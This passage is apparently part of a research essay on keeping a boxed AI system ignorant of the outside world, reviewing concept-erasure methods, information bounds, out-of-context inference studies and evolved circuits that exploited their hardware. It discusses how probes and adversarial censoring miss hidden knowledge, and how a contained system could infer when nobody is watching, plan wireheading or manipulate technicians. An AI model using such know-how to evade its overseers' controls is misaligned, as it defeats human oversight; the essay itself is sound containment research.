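Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked the representation directly. They trained networks on Twitter messages for two tasks, predicting whether a message was positive or negative and whether it mentioned another user. An adversary tried to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the internal representation, and training made the adversary fail. They then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same design as the adversary on the same messages.

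In the experiment on sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy after 50 passes through the data was 49.0 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, but the fresh probe reached 56.0 percent. On 166,000 messages not used in the adversarial training, a probe reached 59.7 percent. The other experiments showed the same pattern.

| Task | Fact to hide | Probe's accuracy without adversarial training | Fresh probe's accuracy after adversarial training |
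|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention of a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention of a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention of a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary did remove some information, especially about race. An accuracy of 56 percent amounts to only about 0.01 bits per message, but small leaks add up when the fact stays the same. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 readings at 56 percent would be right about 89 percent of the time. A probe, or the network itself, gets many more readings than that from a reactor that runs for months.

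Elazar and Goldberg found the gap surprising. They considered whether the encoder had only memorised how to hide the fact in its training messages, but then a fresh probe should have failed on those messages, and it scored between 58 and 64 percent. A likely explanation is that the adversary must learn from a representation that keeps changing, and the encoder only has to defeat that one adversary. A probe trained afterwards has more time to learn because the representation is fixed.

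Stronger adversaries helped only partly. Using five at once lowered the fresh probe's accuracy in the sentiment and race experiment from 56.0 to 54.8 percent, but with ten the network could not learn its main task. Multiplying the reversed gradient by five also reduced sentiment prediction to chance. When the researchers correlated race with sentiment in the data, larger adversaries left more information behind than the standard one. Elazar and Goldberg recommend using a separately trained probe, preferably on new data, instead of trusting the adversary's own score.

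The choice of probe also matters. Xu and colleagues repeated this kind of censoring on three datasets from fairness research, including *Adult*, using several families of neural network as adversaries. Censoring generally worked against the family used in training, but other families extracted more of the censored information.

### Exact erasure for linear probes

For linear probes, a formula can replace the contest with an adversary. Nora Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that no linear probe can beat a constant guess exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the fact. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the fact and each number in the representation. Their method, LEACE, achieves it with the smallest possible change to the representation, measured by average squared distance:

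*r*(*x*) = *x* − W⁺PW(*x* − μ).

Here *x* is the representation at one moment and μ is its overall average. W rescales the data to have equal spread in every direction, P picks out the part correlated with the fact, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

A representation might consist of two uncorrelated numbers with equal spread. The first averages 3 when the lights are on and 1 when they are off, and the second averages 5 either way. If the lights are on half the time, LEACE always sets the first number to 2 and leaves the second unchanged. Linear probes can then do no better than guessing whether the lights are on. LEACE also erases anything else the first number carried, such as the reactor's pressure.

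Now suppose that each number is either 1 or −1, and that the lights are on whenever the two match. If each number is positive half the time whether the lights are on or off, its average is zero in both cases, so LEACE changes nothing and a linear probe learns nothing about the lights. But the product of the two numbers is 1 when the lights are on and −1 when they are off. The network's later layers could compute something similar, so Belrose and colleagues also apply LEACE at every layer in turn, which removes the fact again wherever it reappears in a linear form.

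*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) studies chest X-rays that a hospital shares as internal representations instead of images. Recipients are allowed to learn whether a patient has a collapsed lung, but not whether the patient has a chest tube. Because the two are strongly associated, the diagnosis alone reveals a good deal about whether there is a tube. The unwanted knowledge is whatever the representation reveals about the tube beyond that, so the diagnosis plays the role of LaVictoire's baseline.

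He and colleagues prove that two reasonable demands conflict. One is LEACE's, that the average representation is the same with and without a tube. The other is that the tube makes no difference to the average among patients with the same diagnosis. Let *m*₁ be the average representation of patients with a collapsed lung and *m*₀ that of patients without one. Let π₁ be the share of patients with a tube who have the diagnosis, and π₀ the share among those without a tube. If the second demand holds, the overall averages with and without a tube differ by

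(π₁ − π₀)(*m*₁ − *m*₀).

The first demand requires this to be zero. Since tubes and diagnoses are associated, π₁ and π₀ differ, so *m*₁ and *m*₀ would have to be equal. A linear model could then no longer identify the diagnosis, although the data were shared for that purpose. An operator who wants to keep the permitted knowledge must choose between the two demands.

LEACE is built on the choice that suits LaVictoire less well. After He and colleagues applied it to the hospital data, an attack on the whole set of patients did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, so the erased data would pass an inspection that only compares those two scores. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The team also tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, and this kind of leak persisted in all four vision models they tried.

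Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages only among patients with the same diagnosis. On the X-rays, linear models regained most of the performance they had lost with LEACE, and leakage beyond what the diagnosis reveals stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. Of all these methods, TC-LEACE comes closest to erasing only the excess, though its guarantee covers only linear probes and the data used to fit it.

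### Nonlinear erasure and its price

An operator who wants protection against every probe, whatever its form, faces a harder problem. As recently as July 2025, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described it as largely open. Part of the difficulty is a limit that no method can beat. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a bound on how much of a representation can survive. If *R* is the original representation and *R*′ the erased one, and no information about the fact *S* remains, then

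I(*R*′; *R*) ≤ H(*R* | *S*).

The right-hand side is the uncertainty that remains about the representation once the fact is known. Mutual information is the right measure because the aim is to stop even an ideal predictor.

Suppose the representation has four equally likely values, for a hot or cool reactor combined with lights on or off, and so carries 2 bits. Once the lights are known, 1 bit remains, so an eraser can remove the information about the lights and keep the reactor's state. If the reactor is hot exactly when the lights are on, nothing remains, and perfectly erasing the information about the lights also erases everything the representation held about the reactor. Even in favourable cases, it may be impossible to reach the bound. The paper's method reaches it when each value of the fact comes with the same set of probabilities, up to relabelling, and otherwise loses more information.

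A related bound covers partial erasure, which is closer to LaVictoire's plan. An operator who keeps *u* bits of the representation leaks at least *u* − H(*R* | *S*) bits. With the four equally likely values, keeping 1.5 bits means leaking at least half a bit about the lights. This gives a rough idea of how much of the representation the allowance for the baseline lets the operator keep.

Practical methods have improved a lot in the past year. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) first tested earlier methods against a range of nonlinear probes. Even after the best earlier method was applied, the probes scored 12 to 14 points above chance on three standard tasks with a language model fine-tuned for the task, and 8 to 12 points above chance with an unmodified one.

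The paper's own method, Obliviator, reduces a statistic that measures how much examples with similar representations also tend to share the hidden fact. With suitable measures of similarity, the statistic's true value is zero only when the representation and the fact are independent. Obliviator lowers it in many small steps designed to preserve the information the task needs, and it left the probes performing close to chance on all three tasks. Erasure reduced task performance less on the representations of more capable language models, apparently because these representations keep different facts better separated. It reduced performance more when the hidden fact was correlated with the task in the data, as it often would be in a laboratory.

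*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) introduced a way to erase a fact while losing considerably less useful information. The method trains an encoder and a decoder, and gives the decoder the fact to be hidden separately. The encoder then doesn't need to store the fact, and is penalized for doing so. The method was tested on short biographies, with the aim of hiding a person's gender while still predicting which of 28 professions they have. With representations from the language model BERT, a probe's accuracy on gender fell to about 56 percent, roughly chance. At that level, profession accuracy was about 74 percent, without using profession labels. Obliviator reached 61 percent with those labels and 56 percent without them.

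Simai and colleagues also prove that if the decoder rebuilds the input perfectly and the erased representation is independent of the fact, no probe of any kind can recover the fact from it, and everything else survives. They make clear that the proof assumes the rest of the content is independent of the fact, and that it doesn't guarantee training will reach this ideal.

These newer methods erase a few labelled attributes from the representations of a trained model. LaVictoire needs to cap what a network knows about a very long list of facts while it is still learning and controlling equipment. The erasure experiments used text, census and hospital records, and images, so they give little direct evidence about a system running a reactor in a sealed box.

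### Questions, baselines and derived facts

Both an adversary and an eraser also need examples labelled with the right answer, so the operators can remove only facts that somebody has recorded. They could easily log the lights and the corridor door for a month. A technician's mood is much harder to log, and nobody will log a fact that hasn't occurred to them. One commenter under LaVictoire's post expected training to find the best solution that doesn't trigger the particular adversary, and another saw no good way to censor all knowledge of the outside.

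The text-conversation test that LaVictoire suggested for the games would detect general skill at dealing with people better than a hundred narrow questions would. But it might miss a system that has learned only one fact about its operators, such as that they read only the first line of a summary.

Choosing a "known-safe" baseline is also less straightforward than it sounds. In 2017, the kind of language model that LaVictoire proposed as a baseline for the text games would have predicted conversation poorly. A present-day language model predicts it far better, so using one as the baseline would permit a detailed understanding of people. Using a fixed and deliberately crude baseline avoids this but erases more.

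Even the facts in a crude baseline model can be dangerous if a more capable system has them. A timetable of the lights next door is harmless in a thermostat, but a capable planner could use it to work out when nobody is watching. Testing the baseline model on its own would not reveal this, because the danger comes from combining the model's facts with a better ability to use them.

A fact can be absent from a representation and still be easy to derive from it. Suppose the operators have erased the temperature of the next room, but the network still represents the temperature of the reactor wall, the rate at which the wall loses heat to the room, and how readily that heat flows, which depends on the speed of a fan. If the wall is at 80 °C and loses 300 watts, at 5 watts per degree of difference, the room must be 60 degrees cooler, at 20 °C. This calculation divides one varying quantity by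 another, so a linear probe could miss the answer while a later layer computes it.

*LEACE* acknowledges that if no probe in a family can read a fact, the model can't use it either, provided the family is powerful enough compared with the model. For a system that reasons over many steps, the probes would need to be about as capable as the system itself and to improve along with it. Even if a probe did find the room's temperature, the operators would face an awkward choice about whether to erase it, because the network needs the same three quantities to control the reactor.

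## What the inside of the box reveals about the outside

The temperature of the next room is only one of the outside facts that a system might work out from inside the cabinet. A sceptic can turn the example into a general argument that no enclosure will keep a capable system ignorant:

1. The objects in the box, and the tasks the operators set, bear traces of the world that made them.
2. Those traces carry information about that world.
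3. A capable reasoner can extract the information.
4. What it extracts is enough to matter.

Most of the disagreement is about extraction, and a good deal of it comes down to what the reasoner knew before it looked.

### Fittings, temperatures and target molecules

Suppose the cabinet's robot arm can measure the tubing it grips. The diameters are 6.35, 9.525 and 12.7 millimetres, all multiples of 3.175. A careful reasoner would guess that the makers build to shared sizes, based on repeatedly halving some unit of length, which is in fact the inch. The reactor wall also warms and cools slightly every 24 hours, so something outside follows a daily cycle. Operators who ask for a higher yield of one particular molecule presumably have a use for it. Drexler has warned that tasks carry information in this way.

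A molecule's structure can reveal who made it. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) trained a classifier to identify a molecule's author from its structure alone, using 1,815 prolific authors from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like molecules. On molecules whose core skeletons did not appear in the training data, its top guess was right 27 percent of the time, and its top five guesses included a right answer 60 percent of the time. Guessing from how often each author appears would have been right 0.03 and 0.15 percent of the time. The classifier's log loss was 5.3 bits, against 10.9 for frequency-based guessing, so the structure supplied about 5.6 bits of usable information about the molecule's author.

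It also revealed the makers' goals. A second model received only a protein's identity and the classifier's guesses about the molecule's author, and predicted whether the molecule would act on that protein. It scored 0.652 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and a similar model given the molecule's structure scored 0.656. Blevins and Quigley conclude that a model can do well by learning which laboratories pursue which targets. That is probably part of the explanation, but they also found that the author guesses preserve much of the molecule's structure, so the second model had indirect access to chemical information.

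Text carries traces of its writers' outlook even on dry subjects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat report in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* that GPT-4.1 shifted left or right on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste after further training on politically slanted answers to only 200 economics questions.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a language model told to be obsessed with cats wrote number sequences, and a second model trained on those sequences sometimes became obsessed with cats too. The effect may not be a general property of data, since the paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a method of further training that uses less compute by adjusting a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged.

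The best objection to the claim about traces is that the builders choose what goes into the box. They could use a thermostat to flatten the daily temperature cycle, or a simulated reactor, which has no fittings to measure. This objection works well for accidental traces but much less well for what the task reveals, because the operators want the molecule for reasons outside the box, and a task that served no outside purpose would be useless to them.

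### A million bits a day

Counting bits gives a firm upper limit on what the cabinet's sensors can deliver. Suppose the thermometer is a 12-bit instrument, meaning that each reading takes one of 4,096 values, and the computer reads it once a second. A day has 86,400 seconds. If *T* is the day's readings and *O* the state of the outside world, then

I(*T*; *O*) ≤ H(*T*) ≤ 12 × 86,400 = 1,036,800 bits.

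However clever the system is, one day of this thermometer can't give it more than about 1.04 million bits about anything.

The limit is very loose, because the readings would reach it only if each were equally likely to take any of the 4,096 values, whatever the reading a second earlier. A real reactor's temperature doesn't jump from 20 °C to 180 °C and back in two seconds. Suppose instead that a reading matches the one before it 90 percent of the time, and otherwise moves one step up or down with equal probability. Each reading then carries about 0.57 bits, and the day's total falls to about 49,000 bits.

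Most of those bits have nothing to do with the outside either. They come from electrical noise in the sensor and from the reactor's own heat, which the system controls and can largely predict. The daily cycle is a slow wave that a reasoner can describe by its average, amplitude, period and peak time, which takes 40 bits at ten bits each. The next day's wave mostly repeats the same information, adding perhaps a few bits if the weather has changed.

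So the thermometer's million bits might contain 40 or 50 about the world outside. Even so few bits can matter, since 33 are enough to single out one person among eight billion. The count also covers only one sensor. It leaves out the other instruments, the wording of the task, irregularities in the computer's timing, and everything the system learned before it arrived in the cabinet, which for a language model is nearly everything it knows.

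Another reply to the sceptic is that the same trace can fit many different worlds. A 24-hour cycle in the readings could come from the sun or from a timer on the building's heating. If both explanations predict the same curve, another month of readings won't distinguish them unless something affects one cause and not the other, such as a cloudy week or a weekend with the heating off.

### Three frames of a falling apple

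The best-known case for extraction is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), which imagines a world where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars begin to flicker, one each second, and each flicker gives one bit. The signal stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, about as many as the cabinet's thermometer sends in four days. Researchers find that the bits form a grid with 512 columns and 256 rows. After ten years of work, their two main theories are that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space and that it encodes a cellular automaton, an array of cells that change according to a simple rule. Then a second grid begins to arrive. Its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory and look nothing like what the leading versions of the cellular automaton theory predict.

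Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". He judges efficiency against Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that would need infinite computing power. It considers every hypothesis a computer could run, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates them all on the evidence.

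He accepts that data have limits. One more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and a repetitive message holds no more information than its compressed version. A bit is also useless for learning about any quantity it is uncorrelated with (strictly, independent of) across the worlds the reasoner thinks possible. He complains that people hear "bounded" and imagine that the bound is comfortably low.

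titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in 2023 with a long attack on the apple. The first few frames do rule out a great many worlds, titotal agrees, and might be enough to establish that objects exist in three dimensions and accelerate as they fall. But the returns diminish quickly, because frame 21 adds very little to the first 20. A 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on delivers plenty of data and almost no information.

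Worse, film of falling apples seems to contradict Newton's law, which implies that two apples attract each other, because the apples fall side by side. At half a metre apart, two small apples pull on each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on each with about ten billion times as much. To explain the fall by gravity, the reasoner has to suppose an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pushes or pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. A webcam pointed at an apple also doesn't record the tiny discrepancies in Mercury's orbit and in the path of starlight near the sun that led physicists to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's.

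titotal also illustrated the argument with one picture of an apple and one of grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics whose code contained no law of gravity. A system in a simulated reactor is in the same position, since the regularities it finds are the programmers' choices.

The two writers are partly arguing about different claims. titotal refutes the idea that three frames would make Newton's theory probable and that even fewer would make Einstein's a serious contender, but Yudkowsky's own wording is weaker. A reasoner that lists every simple theory will have general relativity somewhere on its list, but it would be there before the first frame. The spaceship helps Yudkowsky a little, because Einstein built general relativity on the observation that a person in a closed room can't distinguish gravity from steady acceleration. Still, having a theory on the list isn't enough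 to rely on it, since a reasoner that gives the true theory one chance in a thousand is about ten bits short of certainty.

For the cabinet, Yudkowsky establishes that a fact may be within reach even if the data contain few bits and human experts have failed to find it. titotal establishes that intelligence can't recover a fact that leaves no distinguishable mark on the data, so the observations have to suit the question. Yudkowsky's story rather supports this too, since its characters use 128 new bits to settle what ten years of thought had not.

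titotal adds that a real AI would have far more to go on than two or three frames. The cabinet's system certainly does, because it can choose its own experiments, and Cavendish needed a purpose-built experiment to measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory. The arm could do a good deal to isolate one cause from another inside the box. It can't switch off the sun to see whether the daily cycle stops.

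### Cities under code names

Researchers have tested whether a language model can infer a withheld fact after training on scattered hints about it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced. They wanted to know whether censoring dangerous facts in training data would work if indirect evidence remained.

Researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They then trained ten copies of GPT-3.5 on 25,225 examples each, about 5,000 per city, which gave distances and compass directions between a code-named city and real ones. The real cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the code-named one, so that a close neighbour wouldn't reveal the answer, and the researchers added noise to the distances. No single example identified the city, but the examples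 together did. One distance from Sydney puts the city somewhere on a circle, a distance from a second city leaves two candidate points, and a distance from a third picks one of them.

When the researchers then asked what city the code name stood for, without showing any of the examples, the models named the right one 56 percent of the time on average. The models also put 57 percent of their probability on the right food when given a choice between a local one and others from neighbouring countries. In another task, the models learned how biased a coin was from individual flips. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that lands heads 80 percent of the time with 90 percent confidence. The researchers could tell from the probabilities a model gave which coin it had trained on in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and all eight with GPT-4.

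GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, but the results varied a lot with the wording of the questions and were poor on the harder tasks. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake, because those inferences would be much more complex. There is little reason to expect that judgement to hold for the much stronger models that followed.

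This is difficult to apply to the reactor's network because GPT-3.5 had already learned where Sydney is, how far it is from Paris and what people eat in France. It had to match a new name to a city that was familiar from its training data. A network trained only to run a reactor could perhaps fit coordinates to the distances, but it would have no information about which real places they represent.

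A later study supports the idea that recognition explains much of the result. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city task and several others on Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They found that the extra training often amounted to adding nearly the same vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the internal representation. When they trained such a vector directly, without changing the model itself, the same kind of inference often appeared. They hypothesize that the model already represents the concept and the vector points to it. They call this hypothesis fuzzy, and one finding doesn't fit it well. The vectors usually looked very different from the obvious candidate, which is the difference between the real name's representation and the code name's.

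*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) concerns a model's complementary ability to explain new data using facts from its earlier training. A language model in the cabinet would interpret the fittings and the daily cycle in the same way.

The strongest objection to extraction is that the same process also produces falsehoods. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, trained five language models on made-up people. The training data gave both a city and a language, such as Paris and French, for some people and only a city for others. The models correctly inferred the missing languages, ranking them first or nearly first among the candidates. When the data instead paired unrelated facts, such as the country where people live and the programming language they use, the models extended those pairings to new people too, though less reliably, and in both cases they needed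 only a few examples.

The pairings were coincidences that held throughout the models' data, and the cabinet will contain many like them. If the operators happen to run the hottest reactions in the week when a pump is failing, the network may learn to treat heat as a sign of a bad pump. A system that extracts a lot from little data will therefore form false beliefs about the outside along with true ones. These false beliefs make its plans less likely to work, but they don't make the system much safer for people near it.

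### What physics fixes and what history left open

An AI may be able to work out facts that follow from laws it can observe. It can learn a fact that could easily have been different, such as the word for "valve" in the technicians' language, only by finding a trace of that fact.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, show how much a reasoner can work out about missing data when the rest of the data determines it. They trained chess models only on games with no checks (attacks on the king that the player must answer at once), then showed them the first check in unseen games. The models ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for models that had trained on checks.

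Ordinary chess contains most of what is needed to learn the rule, because players avoid exposing their king in every position. The models still had not fully learned it. Marosi and Antal built pairs of boards and tested two moves on each pair, one legal only on the first board and the other only on the second. The models preferred the legal move on both boards in 65 percent of pairs at the smallest size and 78 percent at the largest, compared with at least 93 percent for models that had trained on checks.

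A convention was much harder to infer. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text in which matching digits mark the two atoms that close a ring. In this experiment, the digits stayed in the text, but training never corrected the model's predictions of the closing digit. The model gave the right digit a probability of 0.0004 and usually wrote another atom instead. After two training steps with the corrections restored, the probability was 0.36. The model had evidently already learned a lot about rings and lacked only the convention for writing them. Withholding a convention therefore protects very little once the system sees it in use.

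Language models trained only on old text offer a rougher test, based on real history. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how many bits per character such models need to store text from before and after their training cutoff. The figure rises from 1.235 to 1.604, or 30 percent, for the paper's own model, and by 30 to 42 percent for most of the other historical models. Training on a great deal of past text did not let the models predict later text equally well. Some of the increase may only reflect a different mix of texts.

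*Lüshi-1840* (2026) follows the effect year by year in a model trained on classical Chinese. The model's surprise at events rises gradually, starting before its 1840 cutoff, because most of its material on the Qing dynasty comes from court chronicles that stop in 1820. The rise also appears in models with other cutoffs, so it is weak evidence about any one date. It fits the view that a model predicts a year's events well when its training data covers that year.

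Physics experiments inside the cabinet can leave basic facts about the outside undetermined. The AI system can use the arm to drop a weight and measure its acceleration as 9.8 metres per second squared. A planet with twice the Earth's radius and half its density would give the same figure, so the experiment doesn't determine the planet's size.

Accidental facts about the outside, on the other hand, can leave clear evidence in the box. Suppose the technicians refill the bottles on five days and then stay away for two. No law of nature requires a seven-day week, so the AI couldn't deduce one by reasoning alone, but it could infer the cycle from the bottle levels within a month. It couldn't learn from them that people call the two days a weekend, or what people do on those days.

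### How much is enough

Even if a system extracts all of this, it may not learn much. It would know that the makers halve their unit of length, live on a 24-hour cycle, rest two days in seven and want a certain molecule. LaVictoire's baseline model would probably include the day and the week anyway. To manipulate a technician, the system would need a language, some idea of what people fear and hope for, and preferably some knowledge of that particular technician. Almost all of that is historical accident, and very little of it can be inferred from a reactor.

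This reassurance is too strong in general, but about right for a network that has only ever run a reactor. It is weakest against harm that needs only a few facts. For example, the refill record, like the timetable of the lights next door, shows when nobody is around, even to a system that doesn't know what a person is.

The objection fails for a language model, which already has the language and the psychology and only has to use the traces to select among things it knows. Blevins and Quigley's classifier needed a list of 1,815 authors' names before it could use 5.6 bits from a molecule to narrow them down. The reactor's network has no such list, so it can treat the target molecule only as a peak on the composition sensor. A language model may recognise the same peak as a blood thinner and conclude that its operators have patients.

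## The system's own hardware as the nearest outside object

The computer next door is an unusual outside object because it carries out every calculation the system makes, yet the arm can't reach it and no sensor points at it. LaVictoire still wants to question the system about it, presumably because of what a system could do with the answers.

Suppose the system's internal representation includes the fact that the computer calculates the yield from the composition sensor's signal and stores it in memory as a number. Raising the actual yield and raising the stored number are then separate goals, and a planner can compare ways of reaching each. This ambiguity, which Cohen and colleagues used their memory penalty to address, makes it possible for a system to plan wireheading. A system that doesn't represent the sensor's wiring or the stored number can't aim to change either, though it might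 still find a way to do so by accident.

Operators can also easily probe the system for knowledge of its hardware, because many computers already log their own temperature, workload and response times. These logs provide labelled examples for the probes.

What counts as knowing about the hardware is harder to decide, because a system can depend on its computer in at least three ways, and only one of them would let it plan.

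### Affected, exploiting, representing

A system is *affected* by its hardware if different hardware would change its output. This is true of practically every neural network. The sum of ten thousand copies of 0.0001 should be exactly 1. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation equivalent to this sum, for which one model of Nvidia processor gave about 0.99999994 and another about 0.99999905. The results differ because computers round after each step and different processors add the numbers in different orders.

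*Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) shows how the order of addition can change a total, using a machine that rounds each result to a whole number. If it adds 100.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 101, and adding 0.5 brings that to 102. If it adds 0.4 and 0.5 first, it gets 1, and adding 100.4 brings that to 101. The order can vary even on one processor. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a test in which a language model received the same input repeatedly on the same graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that runs most large networks). Its output differed from the first run in four of 20 repeats.

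A system *exploits* a regularity in its hardware if its success depends on the hardware having some particular property. For example, if commands from the next room always arrive a tenth of a second late, training will tend to settle on parameters that open the feed valve a tenth of a second early. If the operators then install a faster connection, the valve opens too soon and the yield drops. The network doesn't have to represent the delay in order to exploit it.

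A system *represents* a fact about its hardware if part of its internal representation varies with the fact and the system can use that part for purposes training never specifically rewarded, such as predicting the effect of an action it has not tried. Suppose the delay grows when the computer is busy. A network might track the delay and use it to plan, postponing a delicate step while the delay is long and predicting that a simpler calculation would shorten it.

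Running the system on a different computer tests for the first two relations. If the output changes, the hardware affects the system. If the yield drops, the system was probably exploiting something about the old machine. Representation is harder to establish because someone has to vary the fact, look for it inside the network, and then check whether the network uses it in an unfamiliar situation.

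### A tone detector with no clock

The classic case of exploitation is a circuit that a search produced without a human designer. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the search, which tested every candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can change by rewriting their settings.

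The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and zero for the other. This is easy with a clock, but Thompson allowed no clock and no parts outside a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip. Many people thought it couldn't work. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, and the tones take about a hundred thousand times longer to complete a cycle.

A string of 1,800 bits fixed the settings of the corner. The search started with 50 random strings. A desktop PC loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and scored the string by how much the chip's average output differed between the tones. The best string survived unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from copying and recombining the better strings, with an average of 2.7 random changes to each. The first generation showed no ability to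 tell the tones apart. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which mattered. Only 32 of the 100 did. Some of those had no connected path to the output, yet holding one of them constant still wrecked the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit had come to depend on side effects that chip designers normally try to minimise.

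The circuit's performance also depended on its position on the chip. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson asked whether the circuit would fail on another chip of the same model, but this experiment didn't test that.

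The circuit clearly exploited its hardware, but there is little reason to say that it knew anything about it. The relevant properties of the silicon barely changed during the search, so the circuit had nothing to keep track of. LaVictoire's measurement cannot detect this kind of dependence. A probe's score is how much the representation reduces uncertainty about a fact, and there is no uncertainty about a fact that never changes. In the notation for usable information, H_V(*S*) is zero, so I_V(*R* → *S*) is also zero, however heavily the system relies on *S*. An adversary would have nothing to train on either. The cabinet's network could therefore depend completely on that tenth-of-a-second delay while every probe for it scored zero.

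Temperature is a partial exception because it varied over a range of about 10 °C. The circuit worked throughout that range but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. The frequency at which its output switched changed with temperature, so someone could have used the circuit as a rough thermometer, though that is also weak grounds for saying the circuit knew the temperature.

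### Ten transistors and somebody else's computer

Bird and Layzell's evolved radio is a better test because it picked up something outside itself. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, at 25 kHz. An engineer would normally set the timing with a capacitor, but Layzell supplied none, only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches that could connect them in any arrangement. The score rewarded a steady frequency close to the target. It also rewarded strong output of any kind, because circuits that oscillate are so rare that the search otherwise had no starting point.

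Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits did not oscillate stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, and those signals were steady enough over each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The tracks of the printed circuit board served as an aerial. In many of these circuits, the output voltage also rose when somebody brought a hand close.

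Other circuits in the same line of research came to depend on other objects in the room. Some oscillators stopped when a person unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Earlier ones needed the oscilloscope that was measuring them, because it gave the current a path to ground.

Bird and Layzell do claim that the radio had knowledge, writing that it "determined the nature of its relation to, and knowledge of, the world". They were impressed that the search had found an input, radio waves, that no experimenter had chosen. They argue that a simulation could never do this, because its programmers have to specify in advance everything that a sensor might respond to. That supports the view that a simulated reactor limits outside knowledge better than a physical one. It also suggests that a physical cabinet has more inputs than the sensors its operators have listed.

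"Knowledge" still seems too strong a word for what the radio had. Its output varied with what the PCs were doing, so a probe could have used it to tell whether a machine was transmitting. LaVictoire's test would therefore find outside knowledge in the radio, but no dependence on the silicon in Thompson's circuit. But the radio could only amplify the information. It could not have predicted that its score would collapse if somebody switched the PC off, or acted to prevent it. The radio has the first two of the three relations, plus a signal that a more capable system could have turned into the third.

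The radio is also a real case of trial and error replacing understanding, as it does for the moths. The experimenters wanted an oscillator but rewarded a measurement, and the search raised that measurement by finding a circuit that picked up the PC's signal. The transistors had no model of the PC or the measurement that anyone could have erased.

### Weights that fit one device

Makers of digital chips work hard to ensure that a program runs the same way on every copy. To save energy, some researchers give up this consistency and build networks from analog electronics, light or moving parts, so each copy behaves a little differently. Geoffrey Hinton called the result mortal computation, because the computation dies with the device. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him as saying that the learned parameters "are only useful for that specific hardware instance".

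Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021), in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, used pulses of laser light passing through a crystal as a physical neural network and trained it to tell seven spoken vowels apart. They sent each input through the real crystal, measured what came out, and compared it with the right answer. They used a digital model of the crystal only to compute the gradient for adjusting the pulses. The network reached 93 percent accuracy. When they trained entirely in the digital model and then moved the settings to the real device, accuracy never exceeded about 40 percent, even though the model was good, because small mismatches built up from layer to layer.

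An older experiment shows how little information about the hardware the training procedure needs. Schmitt, Klähn and colleagues (2017), in *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop*, used BrainScaleS, an analog system whose artificial neurons still differed by around 10 percent in several properties after calibration. They trained a small network in software to recognise handwritten digits and copied it onto the hardware. *The Operating System of the Neuromorphic BrainScaleS-1 System* (2020) recounts that the copy performed worse and that further training with the hardware in the loop restored its performance. After a few tens of rounds, its performance was close to that of the software version. The algorithm never received the exact properties of any neuron. Its only information about the hardware was the activity the hardware produced, and it adjusted the weights to compensate.

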